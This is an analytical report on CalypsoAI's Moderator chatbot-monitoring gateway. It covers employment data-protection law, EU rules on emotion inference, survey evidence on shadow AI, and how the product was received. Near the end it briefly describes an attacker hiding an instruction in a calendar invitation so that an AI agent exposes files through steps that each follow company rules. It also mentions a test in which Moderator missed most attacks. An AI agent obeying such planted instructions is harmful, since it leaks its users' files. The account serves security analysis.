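British data-protection law allows employers to monitor workers under certain conditions. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Employment practices and data protection* (October 2023) that employers must have a clear purpose and choose the least intrusive means of achieving it. As good practice rather than a legal requirement, it also advises them not to monitor workers "just in case". The ICO still publishes this guidance, with a notice that the data-protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force.

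In one ICO example that closely resembles Moderator, a bank wants to monitor all its staff's emails to guard against fraud and leaks of confidential business information. Like any use of personal data, this requires a lawful basis. The bank should also identify a further legal condition, because the emails may include messages to union representatives or occupational health staff. Trade union membership and health are among the "special category" data that the law protects more strictly. Prompts to a general-purpose chatbot can contain the same kinds of information, and the demographic scanner was designed to detect some of it.

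Consent is rarely a suitable basis, because workers are likely to feel that they can't refuse their employer. The most flexible basis is "legitimate interests", which has three tests: the employer must have a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the worker's interests must not override the employer's. Blocking card numbers and keeping a short-lived log of the blocks would probably pass. Recording the mood of individual employees to prevent leaks would probably fail the necessity test, because the scanners for PII and secrets can prevent leaks without it.

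The ICO also gives the example of an employer that blocks certain websites to minimise misuse "rather than monitor for it". By the same reasoning, an employer could justify block mode with a sparse log more easily than audit mode with a full one. Using audit mode for a few weeks to test a new scanner is easier to defend than leaving audit mode on indefinitely.

An employer must tell workers about the monitoring, except in rare cases that justify covert monitoring, and must assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. It must also give workers the personal information it has collected about them if they formally request it, as the ICO (2023) notes in announcing its guidance. The guidance warns of "function creep", in which an employer gradually uses information for more than it originally intended. A company that introduced Prompt History to prevent leaks would therefore need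 a new justification before using an employee's off-topic prompts in a performance review.

The EU's AI Act also bans the use of AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It does not appear to cover the analysis of text alone, because the European Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the sound of a voice. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the Commission places sentiment analysis of written text outside the ban. However, the law firm Freshfields says that keystroke patterns, meaning the way a person types, count as biometric data. CalypsoAI described its scanner as analysing the content of prompts, which would put it outside the ban as the Commission reads it.

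A court could still take a broader view. The ban refers to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person", and the limit to biometric data comes from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. The Commission's guidelines are also non-binding, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out.

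The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even if the ban does not. In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to detect the emotions of employees and customers in voice recordings, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority wanted a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify them as biometric. An employer that scores the mood of its employees' prompts could therefore face the same objection.

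## Whether a monitored gateway answers shadow AI

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved or cannot see. In the June 2023 announcement that Paladin Capital Group also published, Neil Serebryany called bans and written guidelines "the wrong approaches" to the risks of chatbots and recommended CalypsoAI's products instead. His case for Moderator rests on five premises:

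1. Employees use chatbots whether or not their employer allows it.
2. This exposes confidential data.
3. Bans fail or cost too much.
4. An approved, monitored tool draws employees away from unapproved ones.
5. The gateway sees enough of their use to matter.

Researchers and vendors have surveyed employees' behaviour many times. There is much less evidence on whether a gateway changes it.

### Use without permission

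The best-known case comes from Samsung Electronics. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reported that engineers in the company's chip division had put sensitive information into ChatGPT three times. According to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023), one employee pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to have the minutes written. Samsung announced its ban only after these leaks, so they do not show that employees will defy a ban.

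The largest later survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). KPMG advises companies on AI, but neither body sells a product like Moderator. The researchers collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The respondents included more than 32,000 workers from 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of these workers, 58 per cent regularly used AI in their jobs. Among those who used it, 70 per cent used free public tools, 42 per cent used tools their employer provided, and 56 per cent had at some point used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to.

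Of the some 27 per cent of workers who never used AI, 14 per cent gave as a reason that their employer had not approved it. They make up about 4 per cent of all workers. This low share is not very surprising, because only about 6 per cent of workers reported a ban.

*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) analysed a government-funded survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany from the second half of 2024. It found that 64 per cent used AI at work, but only about a third of these users had got their main AI tool from their employer. Employers notice less of this use. When Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed 604 companies in the summer of 2025, 8 per cent said their staff widely used private AI tools, 17 per cent knew of isolated cases and another 17 per cent suspected such use (*Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI*, 2025).

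Much of this use breaks no rule. *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*, from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, reports on a survey of about 1,500 German companies in March and April 2026. In the survey, 22 per cent of companies in the information economy and 39 per cent of manufacturers had no clear guidelines on generative AI but generally tolerated it.

Employees look more rebellious in CalypsoAI's own survey. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 1,002 full-time US office workers in June 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Even Security Leaders Are Breaking AI Rules*. CalypsoAI (2025) reported in its headline that 52 per cent were willing to break company policy if AI made their job easier. Fewer admitted to actual conduct: 25 per cent had used AI without checking whether it was allowed, and 28 per cent had submitted proprietary company information so that AI could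 complete a task. Some of the 28 per cent may have broken no rule, because CalypsoAI did not report whether they had used an approved tool.

CalypsoAI blurred the difference between being willing to break company AI policy and actually breaking it. It announced that 42 per cent of security professionals "knowingly use AI against company policy", whereas SecurityInfoWatch reported that 42 per cent would do so if it made their work easier. CalypsoAI also reported that 35 per cent of executives had submitted proprietary information, while SecurityInfoWatch gave the figure as 28 per cent.

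### The risk to confidential data

In the Melbourne survey, 48 per cent of the workers who used AI said they had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. About a third did so at least sometimes. Some of this was probably harmless, since a sales figure the company had already published would also count.

Netskope, which sells a competing gateway, published data from its customers' networks in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report*. At the average organisation, it counted 223 violations of data rules a month in generative AI applications. Users there sent about 18,000 prompts a month, so roughly one prompt in 80 broke a rule. Source code accounted for 42 per cent of the violations, and regulated data, such as health and financial records, for 32 per cent. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data rules for these applications, so the true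 number of leaks is probably higher.

The harm depends partly on the kind of account an employee uses. In early 2023 OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Companies feared that a chatbot might later repeat their secrets to strangers, although Jo reported that it was unclear whether Samsung's information ever reached other users.

Business versions removed much of this particular risk. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise later in 2023. According to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), the company does not train models on Enterprise customers' data and lets those customers decide how long to keep it. A bank that buys ChatGPT Enterprise still sends its customers' details to another company and has to trust that company's security, but it has much less reason to fear that the details will turn up in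 a stranger's chat.

ChatGPT Enterprise also gained some of Moderator's functions. In July 2024 OpenAI gave employers access to time-stamped records of conversations and uploaded files, much like CalypsoAI's Prompt History. It also added eight connections to other companies' compliance software, including DLP tools. OpenAI says these tools are for "monitoring and deleting sensitive data", which implies that the data has already reached OpenAI. Moderator could stop a prompt before it left the company, and it worked with models from several suppliers. A company that used only ChatGPT and was content for OpenAI to hold its data had little reason to buy a separate gateway.

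### Bans and their costs

Many large companies banned generative AI tools in 2023. *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Amazon had warned its employees in January not to upload confidential information, and that JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT by the time Apple restricted it in May. Samsung's consumer-products division temporarily banned generative AI tools on company computers from 1 May and threatened violators with dismissal. Samsung could not enforce the ban on employees' own devices, so it asked them not to use those devices to upload anything related to the company.

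Samsung restricted outside chatbots for three years and encouraged staff to use its in-house system, Gauss. In June 2026 its consumer-products division allowed ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, as The Korea Times reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea would get ChatGPT Enterprise. The rival chipmaker SK Hynix was also preparing to allow outside AI, starting with work unrelated to "national core technologies", according to Song's *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'* (2026).

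Samsung said it wanted to speed up its adoption of AI and let employees choose the best tool for their work. This supports Serebryany's warning that companies with bans would become "digital laggards". Samsung has not published evidence on whether its ban prevented leaks. Its case also does not show that companies need a gateway to end a ban, since OpenAI attributed the protection at Samsung to the data and access controls built into ChatGPT Enterprise.

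The Melbourne survey's figures on bans cover only workers who used AI, so they leave out everyone who obeyed a ban and stopped. Among users, 67 per cent of those under a ban had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public tools, compared with 33 per cent of those whose employers had no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that outright bans "may be ineffective", but a ban could reduce leaks even if the rate among the remaining users rose. If 60 of a company's 100 employees use chatbots and 20 of them upload company data, the rate is 33 per cent. If only 15 use chatbots after a ban and ten of them upload data, the rate doubles to 67 per cent while the number of people leaking data halves. Companies may also impose bans because they have already had leaks.

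Judging by Netskope's figures, blocking individual applications works fairly well on company networks. The number of generative AI applications it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. But Netskope sells blocking tools, and employees can more easily give up an obscure application when ChatGPT is still available. Few companies now ban generative AI entirely. In the ZEW survey, only 4 per cent of companies in the information economy and 8 per cent of manufacturers did.

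### Whether approved tools replace unapproved ones

Netskope also has the most relevant figures on whether employees move to approved tools. Over the year to October 2025 (the period given by TechCentral.ie), the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 per cent, and the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25 to 62 per cent. Netskope calls this shift encouraging.

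However, the number of people using AI at the average organisation tripled in the same period. The table applies Netskope's percentages to an imaginary company whose AI users increased from 100 to 300. The first column adds up to 99 because Netskope rounded its figures.

| Accounts used | A year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 114 |
| Company only | 21 | 159 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
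| All with a personal account | 78 | 141 |

The share of users with personal accounts fell sharply, but the number of such users rose by about 80 per cent. Company accounts may have attracted people who would otherwise have opened personal ones, so that the number rose less than it would have. Or they may have gone mainly to people who would not otherwise have used AI. It is impossible to tell from Netskope's figures which happened, and some employers probably blocked personal accounts when they introduced company ones.

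About one in seven people with a company account also used a personal one, about the same as a year earlier. The Melbourne survey shows a similar overlap. In it, 70 per cent of AI users chose free public tools and 42 per cent used their employer's, so at least 12 per cent used both.

Some employees have practical reasons for using unapproved AI tools. In December 2025 the information company Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned a survey of more than 500 healthcare workers, of whom 17 per cent had used such tools. Among the care providers who had used them, 45 per cent mainly wanted to work faster, and 24 per cent mainly wanted better functions than the approved tools offered. An approved tool therefore has to be about as good as the public one. Moderator gave access to well-known models, but it also blocked some harmless prompts. It kept a log for the employer too, so an employee with a question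 about medical leave had a good reason to ask it on her own phone.

Arntz and colleagues found that German employees with employer-provided tools used AI more often, received more training, and reported larger productivity gains and more AI-based supervision. The study did not test whether providing such tools made people give up unapproved tools. CalypsoAI does not appear to have published any comparison of the use of unapproved tools before and after a customer installed Moderator, so the claim that Moderator drew employees away from other tools is plausible but unproven.

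### What the gateway could see

Moderator checked only the traffic that passed through it. If a bank employee opened the public ChatGPT site on her work laptop instead of CalypsoAI's chat page, the scanners did not check her prompt and Prompt History did not record it. The bank could prevent this by blocking the site with other software. If she used her own phone and mobile connection, her prompt bypassed both Moderator and the bank's network.

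A company that relied on Moderator therefore still had to block other chatbots on its own computers, even though Serebryany presented the product as an alternative to a ban.

Suppose a company sent all the traffic from its managed accounts through a gateway and did not block personal accounts. As a rough estimate from Netskope's percentages, at least some prompts from 62 per cent of AI users would pass through the gateway, and none from the other 38 per cent. The share with no prompts passing through it is probably higher, because Netskope cannot count people who use AI only on their phones. IDC's *Shadow AI* (2025) reports that 39 per cent of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work, and a further 17 per cent used tools they paid for themselves.

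The people a gateway misses are also likely to be the ones the employer worries about most. Someone who knows that a document is confidential may avoid the monitored tool for that reason. If a dashboard shows few blocked prompts, it could mean that employees are careful or that the careless ones are using unmonitored tools.

A gateway can still be useful without monitoring all AI use. Most employees who paste in a card number do so by mistake, and the gateway may stop them if they are using the approved tool. It is much less suited to measuring unapproved use.

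### SurePath AI

F5 bought SurePath AI, whose software does look for unapproved AI use. The Denver start-up, founded in 2023, had about 19 employees and had raised roughly $6 million, according to GeekWire. Its software monitors a customer's network to find which AI tools and agents employees are using, including ones the customer does not know about. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as opening files or sending messages, as well as produce text.

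F5 (2026) announced the purchase on 22 June, together with a new AI Security Platform. SurePath uses "network redirects" and "out-of-band analysis", so it can examine traffic without being in its path, and it does not need a connection to each application. An employee who opened an unknown chatbot on the company network could therefore appear in SurePath's records even if her prompt never passed through F5 AI Guardrails, Moderator's successor.

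F5 comes close to saying that the purchase fills the gap. It announced the deal under the heading "Closing the AI visibility gap" and wrote that most security teams cannot see the tools their employees adopt without authorisation, "let alone govern" them. But it described the gap as a problem for companies in general, not as a weakness of CalypsoAI's products. In *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* (Alspach, 2026), F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, said that the platform detects the models employees use, tests them for weaknesses and then protects them with guardrails. SurePath provides the detection, and CalypsoAI's technology provides the testing and guardrails.

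SurePath only partly closes the gap. Monitoring the company network does not reveal what an employee types on her own phone over a mobile connection. After finding an unapproved chatbot, the employer still has to decide whether to block it, approve it or provide something better.

F5 has since acknowledged a different limit of inspecting traffic. On 3 December 2026 it agreed to buy Zenity, which secures AI agents, for about $700 million, nearly four times what it paid for CalypsoAI. In *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, Otto (2026) quotes F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, as writing that inspecting traffic is "necessary but no longer sufficient". He was writing about agents, not employees who paste text into chatbots. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a calendar invitation, and an agent that processes it may expose files through a series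 of steps that each comply with the company's rules. To recognise the problem, a security tool needs information about what the agent was supposed to be doing.

### How analysts, investors and customers received Moderator

Outside analysts commented favourably on Moderator but did not report testing it. Andy Thurai of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE in June 2023 that the product might interest companies because training and general policies might not be enough to prevent harmful use. He particularly liked that it helped users check where a model's answer came from, and said it could cite and link to the source. But according to CalypsoAI's manuals, employees had to add the link themselves.

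Intellyx, another analyst firm, said that CalypsoAI was not its customer, so its short brief is more independent than most writing about the product. Intellyx concluded that the right set of scanners could help an organisation "reduce or eliminate risks involved in LLM use". It gave no measurements, and "eliminate" is hard to reconcile with Palit and Woods's later test, in which Moderator missed most attacks.

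Investors were more enthusiastic. Mourad Yesayan, a managing director at Paladin, said that CalypsoAI had been "leading the charge since the beginning", but his firm had just funded the company. The funding rounds and the $180 million sale show that investors and F5 expected the business to be valuable, but they aren't evidence that Moderator reduced leaks.

The awards are no better evidence. The research firm Gartner named CalypsoAI a "Cool Vendor" in 2022, before Moderator existed. In 2025, when the company was already selling the later platform, it was one of the top two finalists in the RSAC security conference's Innovation Sandbox contest and appeared on *Fast Company*'s list of innovative AI companies.

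CalypsoAI named none of Moderator's adopters in June 2023. In August 2025 it named two customers, the data-analysis company Palantir and the branding company SGK, in the standard company description at the end of its survey announcement. It did not say which products they used, how many of their employees used them or whether they had fewer leaks as a result.
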